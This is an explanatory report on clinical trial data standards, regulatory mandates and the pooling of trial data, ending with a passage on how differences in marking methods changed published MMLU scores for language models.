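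CDISC's codes identify the words by number. ADCRLW01 stands for "Word Recall: Word [1]", which could be a different word in every clinical trial. The numbering can be unclear even within one list. On a sample form, the Alzheimer's Disease Cooperative Study's *ADAS* (2016), the tester presents the same ten words three times in three orders, which begin with "bottle", "forest" and "girl". A file with only the code and the score does not show which of these was word 1.

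The order in which participants took the tests is also uncertain, because the people the coalition contacted about each dataset could not say for certain that testers had followed the order on the form. On sponsor 2's form, only one task separates delayed recall from the first word test, while sponsors 1, 4 and 5 put two tasks in between. If testers followed the forms, sponsor 2's participants had less time to forget the words; otherwise, the difference in the table is meaningless. The standard gives delayed recall the same code, ADCDRL, in both arrangements, and relabelling the data cannot show which order testers used.

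The scale's instructions recommend putting word recognition last, and Neville and colleagues also note that no form did so. This may be less serious than it sounds, because *ADAS-Cog Administration and Scoring Manual* (Schafer, Aisen and colleagues, 2012) puts word recognition last only among the main performance tasks, to keep it well away from the first word test. The language ratings, the rating for remembering instructions and optional tasks such as number cancellation come after it. All seven forms fit that pattern.

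### A data standard is not a measurement protocol

The manual is a measurement protocol. Schafer and colleagues tell the tester to sit directly opposite the participant in a quiet room and to give the first instructions for each item word for word. They specify which prompts the tester may use and count a plural as wrong if the word on the card was singular. They also pass on a recommendation that a study not reuse a word list within six months, presumably because participants might remember it.

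CDISC's Alzheimer's guide covers none of this. If a tester gave hints, the inflated word recall scores would go under ADCRL and pass validation, as the late blood pressure reading in trial BP202 passed. At the Institute of Medicine workshop, Vicki Seyfert-Margolis of the FDA warned that converting data poorly can make it worse, for example by losing the link to the original record.

Neville and colleagues also warn that CDISC data standards "should not be confused with protocol standards" for obtaining biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease in the body. They cite research attributing more than 70% of the variability in blood measurements to what happens to the sample before the laboratory analyses it. Amyloid beta, another protein linked to Alzheimer's, sticks to some plastics, so two halves of the same spinal fluid sample can give different readings if they are stored in different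 tubes.

Version 2.0 shows clinics how to record the tube's material, the width of the needle, where it went in, the time of day and how often the sample was frozen and thawed, but does not specify which tube to use. With the recorded details, an analyst can pool only the samples that different trials handled similarly. The standard may also lead a trial team to notice that the tube matters.

Brain scans need the same kind of detail. In positron emission tomography (PET), the patient receives a weakly radioactive tracer and a scanner measures how much of it collects in different parts of the brain. Researchers often divide the signal in the area of interest by the signal in a reference region:

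uptake ratio = signal in the target region / signal in the reference region.

If the target signal is 1.8, a reference region with a signal of 1.2 gives a ratio of 1.5, while one with a signal of 1.5 gives 1.2. Two teams could therefore report different ratios from the same scan. The guide has a place to record the reference region, the tracer, the type of scanner and whether the patient had fasted.

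These fields may be blank in data from older trials. Neville and colleagues say that in many studies no one identified such details as worth collecting, and that published papers and trial protocols often don't describe how staff handled spinal fluid.

### What the pooled database contains

By 2015 the database held records of about 6,500 people from the control groups of 24 trials. Critical Path Institute's *Critical Path For Alzheimer's Disease (CPAD) Database* now lists 12,811 patients from 36 trials of Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, a milder condition that can precede dementia.

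Those totals don't match the table of studies published with them, whose 42 rows add up to 16,434 participants. Three rows are extension studies, which usually follow people from an earlier trial, so they may count some participants twice. Without them, the table still has 39 studies and 13,884 participants. C-Path does not explain the difference, but the totals may be older than the table. C-Path also has a larger collection, which held 73 studies and more than 100,000 patient records in November 2023, according to Sivakumaran, Priest and colleagues (2025) in *Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease (CPAD) Consortium*.

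All the data in the database follow an old edition of the CDISC tables, version 3.1.2, and are spread over 33 domains. C-Path standardised the names of the main existing Alzheimer's medicines, memantine and the acetylcholinesterase inhibitors, but left the names of other medicines as the sponsors had written them. A researcher who wanted to know whether blood pressure drugs affect memory loss would first have to reconcile brand names, generic names and spelling mistakes. This selective conversion fits Compton's advice from the project to convert only the data that people need.

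Consortium members can use the database, and other researchers can apply to use it. More than 200 had received access by the end of 2010. One of them, Lawrence Honig of Columbia University, told Psychiatric News that he had to certify that he would never try to identify the patients. The database includes only limited data on patients who took the drugs being tested, and it omits the exact names of those drugs.

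Researchers also lack information about the trials themselves. C-Path's agreements with the companies oblige it to conceal which dataset came from which study, and it says it cannot supply protocols, publications or registration numbers. Users can work out some features from the records, such as participants' ages, how impaired they were at the start and how often they had check-ups, but they cannot look up which word list a trial used or how its testers were trained. If participants in one trial declined unusually fast, an analyst would struggle to tell whether the patients or the testing was different.

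The Critical Path Institute nevertheless names the studies in its public table and gives publications and registration numbers for many of them. Users can therefore read about the trials, but they cannot tell which records belong to which trial, so they cannot connect a difference in the scores with a difference in method. The missing information often exists in protocols that the companies still have. The obstacle is a contract, which a better data standard would not remove.

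### Guides for other diseases

In 2012 CDISC and C-Path set up the Coalition for Accelerating Standards and Therapies (CFAST) to write more guides. Its partners included the FDA, the National Cancer Institute and TransCelerate, a non-profit founded by large drug companies. An FDA official presented a list of 58 disease areas in which the agency wanted standards by the end of 2017. By January 2017 CDISC had 27 guides, most of them written under CFAST.

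The Parkinson's disease guide came out in January 2013. CFAST worked on it with the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, which had been developing its own data elements for researchers. At the coalition's 2010 meeting, Steve Broadbent of C-Path had warned that two separate standards might confuse investigators, and the institute had promised to keep its elements compatible with CDISC's. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Coalition for Accelerating Standards and Therapies (CFAST) Announces a Resource for Parkinson's* (2013), the guide covers biomarkers as well as clinical scales.

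The asthma standard followed in January 2014, on the same day as version 2.0 of the Alzheimer's guide. Diane Wold of GlaxoSmithKline, who worked on the asthma standard, called it the first created entirely within CFAST. It covers variables for trials of treatments for adults, so a trial in children might need measurements it does not include.

CDISC's guides did not automatically replace academic researchers' own standards. US Alzheimer's research centres, for example, use one called the Uniform Data Set. *Alzheimer's Mapping Project* (Zozus, 2023), published twelve years after version 1.0 of the CDISC guide, described work to match the two standards and identify where they differ.

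## How did the clinical standards become compulsory, and how well do they work?

CDISC began in 1997, and for nearly twenty years companies could choose whether to use its standards. FDA guidance from 1999 told sponsors which type of file to send (Hume, 2023, *No More XPT?*). From 2004 the agency also urged them to arrange their data according to SDTM, and according to Alzforum, about half of clinical trial datasets did so by 2010 and 2011. The FDA wanted the rest to follow because, besides reviewing each company's application, it pools results from different companies and academic researchers to study the long-term safety of medicines, and a common format makes that simpler.

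### The US rule

Congress gave the FDA the power to require electronic submissions in section 745A(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA specifies the format in a guidance document, and sponsors must use it from a date at least 24 months after the final version appears. FDA guidance is normally only advice, but the FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2021) explains that it is binding because Congress explicitly authorised the agency to set the requirement through guidance.

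The FDA published the first final version on 18 December 2014. The deadlines depend on the type of application:

| Application | What the sponsor wants to do | Rule covers trials that began on or after | Automatic check of clinical data on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug application | Sell a new drug | 18 December 2016 | Yes |
| Abbreviated new drug application | Sell a generic copy | 18 December 2016 | Yes |
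| Biologics license application (most types) | Sell a biological product, such as a vaccine | 18 December 2016 | Yes |
| Commercial investigational new drug application | Test in people a drug it hopes to sell | 18 December 2017 | No |

Some FDA documents instead use the wording "after December 17," which means the same thing. Under the rule, a trial begins when its first participant gives informed consent. The rule doesn't apply to a trial whose first participant consented in November 2016, even if it ran until 2021.

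The FDA exempts applications to test products that nobody intends to sell, including those from individual investigators, which leaves much academic research outside the rule. Companies cannot get a waiver to ignore the standards altogether. They can only ask to use a different version, usually one the FDA used to support.

### Two dates for Japan

Accounts of Japan's rule give different dates because the country's regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), accepted CDISC data before requiring it. *Current Status, Challenges, and Opportunities Associated With Implementing Clinical Data Interchange Standards* (Nagai, Ito and colleagues, 2026) reports that the PMDA has accepted the data with new drug applications since October 2016. A workshop programme from DIA (2019), a professional association for drug developers, gives April 2020 as the date submission would become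 mandatory. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare published its *Revision of Basic Principles on Electronic Submission of Study Data* (2020) on 18 March 2020, two weeks before that deadline. The rule therefore became binding in April 2020, after a transition of three and a half years.

### The Data Standards Catalog

The US statute leaves the choice of format to the FDA, which lists its choices in a spreadsheet called the Data Standards Catalog. For each version of a standard, the Catalog gives the dates when the FDA starts and stops supporting it and the dates when sponsors must use it. "Support" means the agency has the software and procedures to receive, review and archive files in that version. The FDA's *Study Data for Submission to CDER and CBER* lists SDTM, ADaM and Define-XML as the supported standards for clinical trials, and a related CDISC standard for animal studies.

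New versions of a standard take years to reach trial data. In an example from the FDA's guidance, a standards body releases an update in February 2024 and the FDA announces its support on 6 May 2025. A one-year notice period starts on 15 March 2026, and the update becomes compulsory for trials that begin after 15 March 2027. An entirely new standard would get two years' notice. A company that started a trial just before the deadline could use the older version and submit the results long afterwards. Anyone pooling a drug's trials may therefore have to reconcile several versions of SDTM.

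The Catalog does not make every disease guide compulsory. The FDA's technical guide of December 2025 lists 24 user guides under the therapeutic areas it supports, including those for schizophrenia, malaria and Huntington's disease, but not those for Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease or asthma. A company testing an Alzheimer's drug must still use SDTM and CDISC's lists of terms. If the company wants to use a guide that the FDA does not support, the agency suggests discussing this at a meeting.

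Software checks each application before a reviewer opens it. The program looks for a table that summarises the trial and reads the start date from it. If the trial falls under the rule, the program looks for the required files, generally the demographics table, the ADaM table with one row per participant and the Define-XML file, and checks that the sponsor has labelled them correctly. A serious error stops the submission before it reaches a reviewer. The FDA may also refuse to file an application for a new drug or biological product, or refuse to receive one for a generic, if the data do not conform to the Catalog.

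The automatic check confirms that the right files are present but checks little of their contents. It also skips the part of an application that holds analyses of data from more than one study, so it would not stop a pooled dataset that ignored the standards.

### Researchers outside the rule

The Alzheimer's standard met with hesitation when it appeared in 2011. ADNI's data dictionaries had served as a model for it, but Paul Aisen, who headed the Alzheimer's Disease Cooperative Study, told Alzforum that neither his group nor ADNI planned to switch to it. Neil Buckholtz of the US National Institute on Aging, which funded the group, noted that the group's trials were not meant for regulators, but he thought the standard was very important for comparing trials.

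Virginia Buckles, who worked at the Dominantly Inherited Alzheimer Network, had a different worry. The network follows families with an early-onset form of the disease, and she said that if it changed its tests and its way of collecting data, it might not be able to use measurements from three years earlier. But the network could have adopted the data standard by converting its records, without changing its tests.

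Conversion takes work, and companies also had doubts about it. Brian Corrigan of Pfizer, which had helped develop the standard, said converting old trials might not be worthwhile for a drug a week away from its application. Enrique Aviles of C-Path argued that the best time to adopt the standard was at the start of a trial, when it required "no more effort" than any other method.

The survey by Nagai and colleagues suggests that this was optimistic, at least for hospitals without specialist staff. They sent a questionnaire to 91 Japanese academic medical centres in the summer of 2024, and 84 replied. Only 20 had implemented any CDISC standard, and only eight of those used CDASH, SDTM and ADaM together. The most common obstacle, which 56 centres named, was the effort and money required. A further 42 lacked people who knew the standards, and 27 saw no need for them. (Centres could give several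 answers.)

Centres that had adopted the standards had a median of five data managers, compared with two at the other centres. Hospitals that run trials for drug approval may need both the standards and more staff, so this difference does not prove that hiring people leads to adoption. Only nine of the 20 adopters planned to keep doing the work themselves or having their own experts check it. Eight had not decided, two intended to stop, and one planned to leave it entirely to outsiders. Across all the centres, 60 wanted help from companies or other institutions, but only five could offer any.

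### Costs without a measured benefit

Companies must use the standards when they apply to sell a drug. Komiyama, Awaji and colleagues (2020) report in *Standardization of Clinical Trial Data in Japanese Pharmaceutical Companies* that the US and Japanese mandates had a major impact on their industry. They expected the standards to make data easier to reuse and combine.

Some companies found the Japanese rule expensive. PhRMA and EFPIA Japan's *PhRMA-EFPIA Joint Survey 2021* (2021) covered American and European drug companies working in Japan. Some respondents said that preparing CDISC data took more than six months and cost more than ¥10 million, about $90,000 at the time. Respondents also gave Japan's particular requirements for electronic data as one reason they applied later there than elsewhere. Only 14% of the companies felt that reviewers were using the CDISC data, but companies can't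 watch reviewers at work, and they had an interest in lighter rules.

No one appears to have soundly measured whether the mandates have made reviews faster or cheaper. The "Impact of Requiring Standards" section of the FDA's *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program 2025 Annual Assessment* (2026) gives no figures for review time or cost. The assessment does report that almost all applications required to use the FDA's electronic folder structure did so, but that rule covers how companies organise an application and is separate from the rule on study data.

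The evidence of savings for sponsors is also weak. Kamble cites a practitioners' guide in which reusable programs shortened the work of creating datasets, but the guide's examples are anonymous and it gives no method for measuring the time. Kamble also describes an academic group that rebuilt its SDTM tables every two weeks during a trial, so it could fix problems soon after they arose, but the group had nothing to compare this with.

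Researchers could use the start date in the US rule to compare reviews of trials that began shortly before 18 December 2016 with reviews of trials that began shortly afterwards. This comparison would probably understate the benefit of the standards, because many sponsors were already using SDTM voluntarily.

### How much of the data is standard?

Sponsors can comply with the rule and still use many variables of their own. Kamble reports an analysis of 325 studies from 124 sponsors that counted the nonstandard variables in supplemental tables. The number ranged from 1 to 618 per study, with a median of 65.5 and a mean of 84.

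Only 44% of these variables followed the recommended practice of beginning the name with the code of the table they extend. ECITRPYN, the variable for an interrupted treatment, follows it by beginning with EC, the code of the table it extends. A company that sells validation software did the analysis and presented it at a conference, so the studies may not be typical of the industry.

If the mean is roughly right, someone who pools ten trials has about 840 nonstandard variables to examine, although trials from one sponsor probably share many of them. Better names would show which table each variable belongs to, but not whether two sponsors had asked the same question. A trial of a new kind of treatment may need to record things that no standard covers, so a high count isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness.

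### A file format from 1989

The FDA still requires sponsors to send every dataset in version 5 of the SAS transport format, known as XPORT or XPT. SAS is a statistics program, and the format dates from 1989. It is open, so other programs can read and write it, but it imposes limits that now look strange:

- A variable's name can have at most eight characters, and its descriptive label at most 40.
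- Names and labels can use only ASCII, a basic set of English letters, digits and symbols.
- The format offers few data types and little room for metadata.
- Every text column has a fixed width, so short entries waste space.

The first limit explains why CDISC's names are so cryptic. VSORRESU and VSTESTCD are each eight characters long. Hume, who leads CDISC's data science team, says the format has constrained the design of the standards, so its effects remain even after an analyst converts the files to a newer one.

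The restriction on characters causes problems for scientific text as well as for foreign languages. The FDA allows a wider character set for the values in a table but advises against it, because software may display the characters wrongly or cut the text short. The agency also warns sponsors to keep certain character codes out of some laboratory fields, including, in one common encoding, the code for µ, the symbol for "micro" in units such as µg.

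Fixed widths can make files much larger than necessary. Suppose a table has a million rows and its longest participant identifier has 18 characters. If the sponsor sets the column's width to 200, the column takes up 200 megabytes instead of 18. The FDA therefore tells sponsors to trim each column to the length of its longest value. Sponsors must also split any dataset larger than 5 gigabytes and submit the pieces along with the original.

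### The attempt to replace it

CDISC's proposed replacement is Dataset-JSON. It stores tables in JSON, a text format that websites and many programming languages use to exchange data. In 2022 the FDA compared JSON with XML and a later version of XPORT, and preferred JSON. It then ran a pilot with CDISC and PHUSE, an association for people who work with drug companies' data, from September 2023 to April 2024.

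Duke-Margolis (2025), a health policy institute at Duke University, reports that 95% of the pilot's conversions to JSON and back succeeded. But 43% of participants were unsure whether the new files represented the data accurately, partly because they had no agreed tool for checking. The institute still favoured the change, and asked the FDA to help fill gaps like this and to let companies make test submissions without penalty.

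The FDA's notice *Electronic Study Data Submission; Data Standards* (9 April 2025) asked for comments on adopting Dataset-JSON version 1.1 as a long-term replacement for XPORT. The agency also tested the format that year on five clinical and three animal or laboratory studies. Companies sent each dataset as the original XPORT file, as a JSON version, and as the JSON version converted back to XPORT. The FDA wanted to confirm that it could receive all three and that the data were unchanged.

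In its June 2026 assessment, the FDA concluded that Dataset-JSON was no better than its existing processes and that adopting it too early could make reviewers less productive. The agency plans to take part in more tests but has set no dates. The FDA's *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program Action Plan* (2026), from the same month, lists development and testing as in progress and adoption as pending. For now, sponsors must still use the 1989 format.

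The test could not have shown the main advantage that CDISC expects, because every dataset began as an XPORT file and so already had short names and contents that fitted the old limits. Hume had described a plan in two phases. JSON would first carry the same data as XPORT, and CDISC would later revise its standards to use longer names and richer metadata. Hume expected larger benefits from the second phase. The FDA's result is a reasonable argument against a quick switch, but it does not show whether the standards would be better without the old limits.

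### Data from health records

On 23 April 2025, two weeks after the Dataset-JSON notice, the FDA asked whether companies could use another standard, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), to submit studies based on real-world data, such as hospital records and insurance claims. FHIR is an HL7 standard for exchanging health records between computer systems, and US health authorities adopted it for nationwide use in 2020. The FDA accepted comments until 23 June.

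Converting real-world data to CDISC's tables can be difficult. The law firm Covington notes that standards represent information such as a patient's medicines differently, and that the FDA typically expects a detailed account of how the conversion preserved the data's meaning. Duke-Margolis says that SDTM and ADaM do not suit the complexity of real-world data and that some information may be lost.

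FHIR and Dataset-JSON can both use JSON, but FHIR arranges facts as linked records about a patient's care, while Dataset-JSON holds tables. A program that can open both kinds of file still needs rules for converting one arrangement into the other. The institute therefore overstates the connection when it describes FHIR as containing the Dataset-JSON format.

The FDA is helping to build such a map. According to its June 2026 action plan, experts have checked a set of matches between FHIR and SDTM, and the National Cancer Institute will publish the matches. A better link could also help ordinary trials, because staff often copy information by hand from a patient's health record into the trial's forms, which is slow and introduces mistakes. The FDA and the University of California, San Francisco, are working on transferring this information directly in a breast cancer trial called I-SPY 2.2.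 The FDA has not added FHIR to its list of supported standards for study data.

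## Can clinical trials be pooled without a common standard?

Researchers were pooling patients' records several years before CDISC existed. The Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group, a worldwide network of research teams, began in 1985. According to *Meta-analysis of randomized clinical trials in the era of individual patient data*, the group was routinely asking trial teams for individual records in the early 1990s. It has since identified more than 600 trials and collected records from more than 400 of them, covering 460,000 women.

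The group decides which facts it needs and asks each team for them. For *Trastuzumab for early-stage, HER2-positive breast cancer*, an analysis of seven trials of one drug, it asked for each woman's treatment, age, menopausal status and body-mass index, details of her tumour, the dates and sites of any recurrence, and the date and cause of death. This list works as a small data standard, but the teams had to follow it only when they answered the request, long after they had designed their trials. Pooling is also easier because a date of death means the same thing in every hospital. Dates of recurrence are less comparable, because a clinic that scans its patients more often will find a returning tumour sooner.

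Side effects are a harder test, because trials record thousands of different ones and describe them in many ways.

### Twenty-eight statin trials

Millions of people take statins to lower their cholesterol. The drugs' labels list possible side effects such as depression and poor sleep, mainly because of studies that were not randomised or in which people knew what they were taking. In 2016, the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, which brings together the investigators and sponsors of the large statin trials, planned to check every adverse event those trials had recorded. Its *Protocol for analyses of adverse event data from randomized controlled trials* explains that many of the larger trials could each have detected a harm affecting an extra 10 to 20 people per 1,000 each year, but could have missed a smaller one.

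*Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* (2022) reports that the collaboration asked each trial for its protocol, blank case report forms, coding systems and all individual records containing adverse events. It also asked when and why participants had stopped treatment, which other medicines they took and what their laboratory results were. It received 845 datasets from 28 trials, with 181,973 participants and 30,495 variables. A kidney transplant trial with 2,102 participants supplied 5,654 variables, while the Heart Protection Study, with 20,536 participants, supplied 392.

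Only two of the 28 trials sent their data in SDTM format, and both had converted the data after the trial ended. Most of the trials were older than SDTM. The collaboration chose SDTM as the common layout but thought it inappropriate to follow the standard rigidly. It used 13 of the 46 domains then available and 121 variables, including 13 that it created.

The adverse events took more work. Seventeen trials had coded them with various versions of the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which has more than 77,000 terms at its most detailed level. Nine had used versions of the International Classification of Diseases, one had used both systems, and one had no recognisable system. Most trials had also recorded some events in free text.

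A program compared each of the 1.2 million events with a single version of MedDRA and matched about two-thirds. The staff coded the other 401,684 by hand, without knowing whether the participant had taken the statin. At least two people coded each of these events, and two clinicians handled those that might involve muscle problems or diabetes. Many events had the same wording, so the manual work covered 32,605 distinct terms. The program matched more than 90% of events in some trials and less than 5% in others, depending partly on how each trial had coded them.

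In *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) used 19 of the trials, with 123,940 participants, to test 66 side effects. They found significant increases in only four: two groups of abnormal liver tests, changes in the urine, and swelling. (The collaboration had already reported effects on muscles and diabetes.) Each year, swelling affected 1.38% of people on statins and 1.31% of those on placebo, a difference of less than one person per 1,000. According to the plan, a single trial could be expected to detect only much larger differences.

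These results show that researchers can soundly pool trials that did not follow a common standard while they were running. Standards still helped, because SDTM and MedDRA gave the collaboration a layout and vocabulary it would otherwise have had to invent.

### Why the trials did not have to be identical

Recoding could not change how investigators had looked for side effects. Suppose investigators in one trial ask about swollen ankles at every visit and find them in 110 of 1,000 people on the drug and 100 of 1,000 on placebo. In another trial, investigators record swelling only when people complain, and find it in 11 of 1,000 on the drug and 10 of 1,000 on placebo. The first trial reports ten times as much swelling, but the drug raises the rate by 10% in both. Much of the difference between methods cancels out because each trial uses the same method for both of its groups.

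Reith and colleagues relied on such comparisons within trials. For each trial, they took the number of people on the statin who had the side effect and subtracted the number expected if the drug made no difference. They also calculated the variance of this figure, which measures how much it could vary by chance. They then added up the differences from all the trials to get S, and the variances to get V:

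log of the rate ratio = S / V, with a 95% confidence interval of S / V ± 1.96 / √V.

If two trials had differences of 10 and 20, with variances of 25 and 50, the summed difference S would be 30 and the summed variance V would be 75. The log of the rate ratio would be S/V, or 0.4, so the side effect would be 49% more common on the drug, with a confidence interval from 19% to 87%.

This method also met the terms of some sponsors, who let the collaboration work on their records only inside a secure online platform and take out only summary results. The analysts could recode the records there and export each trial's totals, but even with a common standard they could not have put all 28 trials in one file.

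### What the FDA asked antidepressant makers for

In 2003, GlaxoSmithKline reported that suicidal behaviour was more common among children taking its antidepressant paroxetine than among those on placebo. The FDA asked the makers of other antidepressants to search their own trials for similar events. The events they reported as "possibly suicide-related" were so varied that the agency doubted whether all of them involved suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

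Columbia University assembled ten experts to reclassify the events without knowing which treatment each child had received. *Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA)* describes the system they used to classify 427 events from 25 trials. The experts also reviewed accidental injuries and overdoses in case the companies had missed some suicide attempts. The FDA's pooled analysis then found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of children on the drugs and 2% of those on placebo.

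The agency next examined trials in adults. Laughren (2006), in *Overview for December 13 Meeting of Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee (PDAC)*, introduced the results, and the accompanying papers include the FDA's letter to the companies. The agency was already encouraging sponsors to use SDTM when it sent the letter in 2005, but the letter set out a simpler table made for this one question. Each participant had one row with 23 variables, including these:

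| Variable | What the company entered |
|---|---|
| AGE | Age in years |
| GENDER | 1 for female, 2 for male |
| TXARM | 1 for the drug, 2 for placebo, 3 for a comparison drug |
| EVENT | 0 for no event, 1 for suicide, 2 for a suicide attempt, 3 for preparations, 4 for suicidal thoughts; other codes for unclear cases |
| EVENTDAY | Days from the first dose to the first event of the most severe kind |

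The companies had to send the table as a SAS transport file. The letter also required them to search their databases for events using pieces of text such as "overdos-", "cut" and "gas", remove false matches (a search for "gas" also finds "epigastric pain"), and describe each remaining case without revealing the treatment. Three trained raters classified each description separately and discussed any disagreement.

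Stone, Laughren and colleagues (2009), in *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults*, report that the FDA specified the format, definitions and classification process but let each company retrieve its records in its own way. The final analysis covered 372 trials and 99,231 adults. Among people with psychiatric conditions, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 62% higher on the drugs than on placebo for those under 25, although that estimate was also compatible with no increase. The odds were 21% lower for those aged 25 to 64 and 63% lower for those 65 and over.

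### Did the definitions matter more than the format?

The FDA's experience suggests that differences in definitions were harder to resolve than differences in coding. A programmer can convert a company's codes for male and female with one instruction, but somebody has to read an account of what happened to decide whether a cut was an accident or a suicide attempt. If the companies had all sent perfect SDTM files but counted different events as suicidal, the FDA would still have needed the raters.

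But Stone and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier analysis by Gunnell and colleagues (2005), who had less detailed data and classified events differently. The odds ratios (the odds on the drug divided by the odds on placebo) were similar. For suicidal thoughts, the ratio was 0.79 in the earlier analysis and 0.76 in the FDA's. For nonfatal self-harm, the ratios were 1.29 and 1.25.

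This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two analyses included some of the same trials and Laughren's memo had given the earlier self-harm figure as 1.6. Another earlier analysis compared two classes of antidepressant and found an odds ratio for suicide attempts of 0.88, while the FDA's analysis found 1.11. The differences could all be due to chance. Still, changing the definitions did not obviously overturn the overall results.

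Individual patient records made a clearer difference. Gunnell's team did not have them, so it could not split the results by age to find the age pattern.

Some pooling projects don't require a common format. The 2023 protocol *Are there inequalities in the attendance and effectiveness of behavioural weight management* asks trial teams for Excel files but accepts any format, and it asks for detailed definitions of every measure. The researchers plan to recalculate each trial's basic results and ask its team about any differences from the published paper. This check could expose a misunderstood variable.

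### Alzheimer's trials that already used the standards

A pool announced in 2026 is a test of whether a common standard is enough. Vivli, a platform for sharing clinical trial data, and the Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative are offering researchers combined data on 7,089 people who took a placebo. The initiative's *Alzheimer's Trials Data Discovery Challenge* says the data come from 11 trials by AstraZeneca, Lilly, Johnson & Johnson, Roche and Takeda.

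According to a project description on the website Researchclopedia, which appears to refer to this dataset, the source files were in SDTM and ADaM, but the project still had to align their structure and content, including demographic information and disease-specific measurements, to merge them. Files that follow CDISC's standards can still differ in which version they use, their nonstandard variables and the choices the standards leave to sponsors.

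The organisers offer cognitive scores, brain scans, genetic data and other variables only "where collected by each study", so some trials' data will have gaps. The trials may also have used different reference regions to calculate uptake ratios from brain scans.

A placebo-only pool is more vulnerable to such differences than the statin analysis was. Researchers want to know, among other things, how fast the disease progresses in different people. If participants in one trial seem to decline faster, the cause may be the patients or the way staff tested them. The pool has no treated group from the same trial, so analysts can't cancel out the effect of the testing by comparing the two groups. Researchers also want to compare men with women, which is less risky because analysts can do it within each trial.

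The organisers scheduled the data for delivery on 1 November 2026 and set a deadline of 1 February 2027 for up to 24 teams to submit their findings. The case shows that standard files still needed work before anyone could merge them, but it does not yet show whether the teams can answer the questions with the merged data.

### The case for agreeing beforehand

The breast cancer and statin collaborations pooled trials without a common standard, so some supporters of standards are wrong to claim that this is impossible. Facile, Muhlbradt and colleagues (2022), for example, write in *Use of Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC) Standards for Real-world Data* that the different formats and terms in academic and public health data "do not allow for the data to be consolidated, compared, and shared". A better argument for standards is that converting data afterwards is slow, loses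 information and has to be repeated for each project.

Ten years passed between the statin plan and the paper on labels. Obtaining and analysing the data took some of that time. The collaboration says the project needed considerable staff resources even with streamlined methods, but it gives no figure for staff hours. The FDA finished its review of the adult trials just under two years after its first letter. It revised its request three times, and several companies had to send corrected data.

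The FDA worked faster partly because it asked for less data, but its table left out information. The table recorded only each person's most severe event, so the FDA could not count everyone who had suicidal thoughts. Some of them were listed only under a suicide attempt. Anyone who wanted to study another side effect would have had to go back to the companies. The statin collaboration converted every kind of adverse event and could reuse the converted data, as in *Effects of statin therapy on diagnoses of new-onset diabetes and worsening glycaemia*. It also lost some detail, because the data from three trials gave a few events only in broad categories to protect participants' identities.

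Alzheimer's researchers have repeated some of the work of pooling trials. C-Path already had a pooled database in SDTM when Karten requested five more Lilly studies through Vivli in *Development of model-informed drug development tools for Alzheimer’s Disease*. The plan was to combine them with other data and model how the disease progresses. One of the five appears to be IDENTITY-2, which is also among the 11 trials in the 2026 dataset.

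Sharing the converted data can avoid this repetition. *Alzheimer's Clinical Research Data via R Packages* (Donohue, Hussen and colleagues, 2025) describes software packages that contain data from ADNI and two other Alzheimer's studies, with variables matched to ADaM, and another package that combines the data from all three. Paul Aisen, a member of the team, had said in 2011 that ADNI did not plan to switch to the CDISC standard. ADNI's researchers could keep their own system and convert the data later for everyone.

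### A lower cost for each comparison

An invented example shows how these costs add up. Suppose it takes 200 hours to convert and align a finished trial, but only 100 extra hours to follow a standard from the start. Every project that uses standard data still spends 40 hours per trial aligning definitions. For ten trials, the total hours are:

| Approach | One pooling project | Three pooling projects |
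|---|---|---|
| Each project converts the trials itself | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| The first project converts them and shares the result | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| The trials follow the standard from the start | 1,400 | 2,200 |

The standard saves the most work when many people reuse the same trials, but researchers have to adopt it before they know which trials anyone will want to pool. If 50 trials follow the standard and three projects use only ten of them, the total is 6,200 hours, slightly more than if each project had converted the ten trials itself. Companies that must use CDISC standards for regulators do most of this work anyway, so preparing their trials for pooling adds little. A university hospital that does not submit data to regulators has less reason to adopt the standard.

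A determined and well-funded group can do without these savings of labour, but it cannot recover facts that nobody recorded. If researchers will need the time of each blood pressure reading, they must agree to record it before the trial begins. A shared form or a line in the trial's protocol can remind them to do so.

The successful collaborations may also make conversion look easier than it usually is. Statins and breast cancer treatments affect enough people to justify years of work. Researchers with a less important question may give up when they find that the files are incompatible, and they rarely publish papers about abandoned attempts.

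## How much does an AI score depend on how the test was run?

The statin researchers could combine trials that had looked for side effects in different ways because each trial had its own placebo group. A published AI score usually has no equivalent control. When readers compare one company's score for its model with another company's score for a rival model, they can't cancel out any differences in how the companies ran the benchmark.

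### Three ways to mark a multiple-choice test

In 2023, users of a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's model LLaMA 65B scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. The benchmark was Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of questions in 57 subjects with four possible answers each. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) describes how the company, which ran the ranking, tested several models with three sets of software:

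| Model | HELM | Original MMLU code | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3% | 58.4% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) comes from Stanford University. The EleutherAI harness, which supplied the leaderboard's scores, comes from a non-profit research lab.

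All three programs showed the model five solved examples and then the question, with small differences in wording. They differed more in how they marked the answer. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The original code chose the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM chose the most probable token overall, so if that token wasn't one of the four letters, the model got the question wrong even if it ranked the right letter above the other three. EleutherAI's harness calculated the probability of each complete answer, rather than of the letter alone, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

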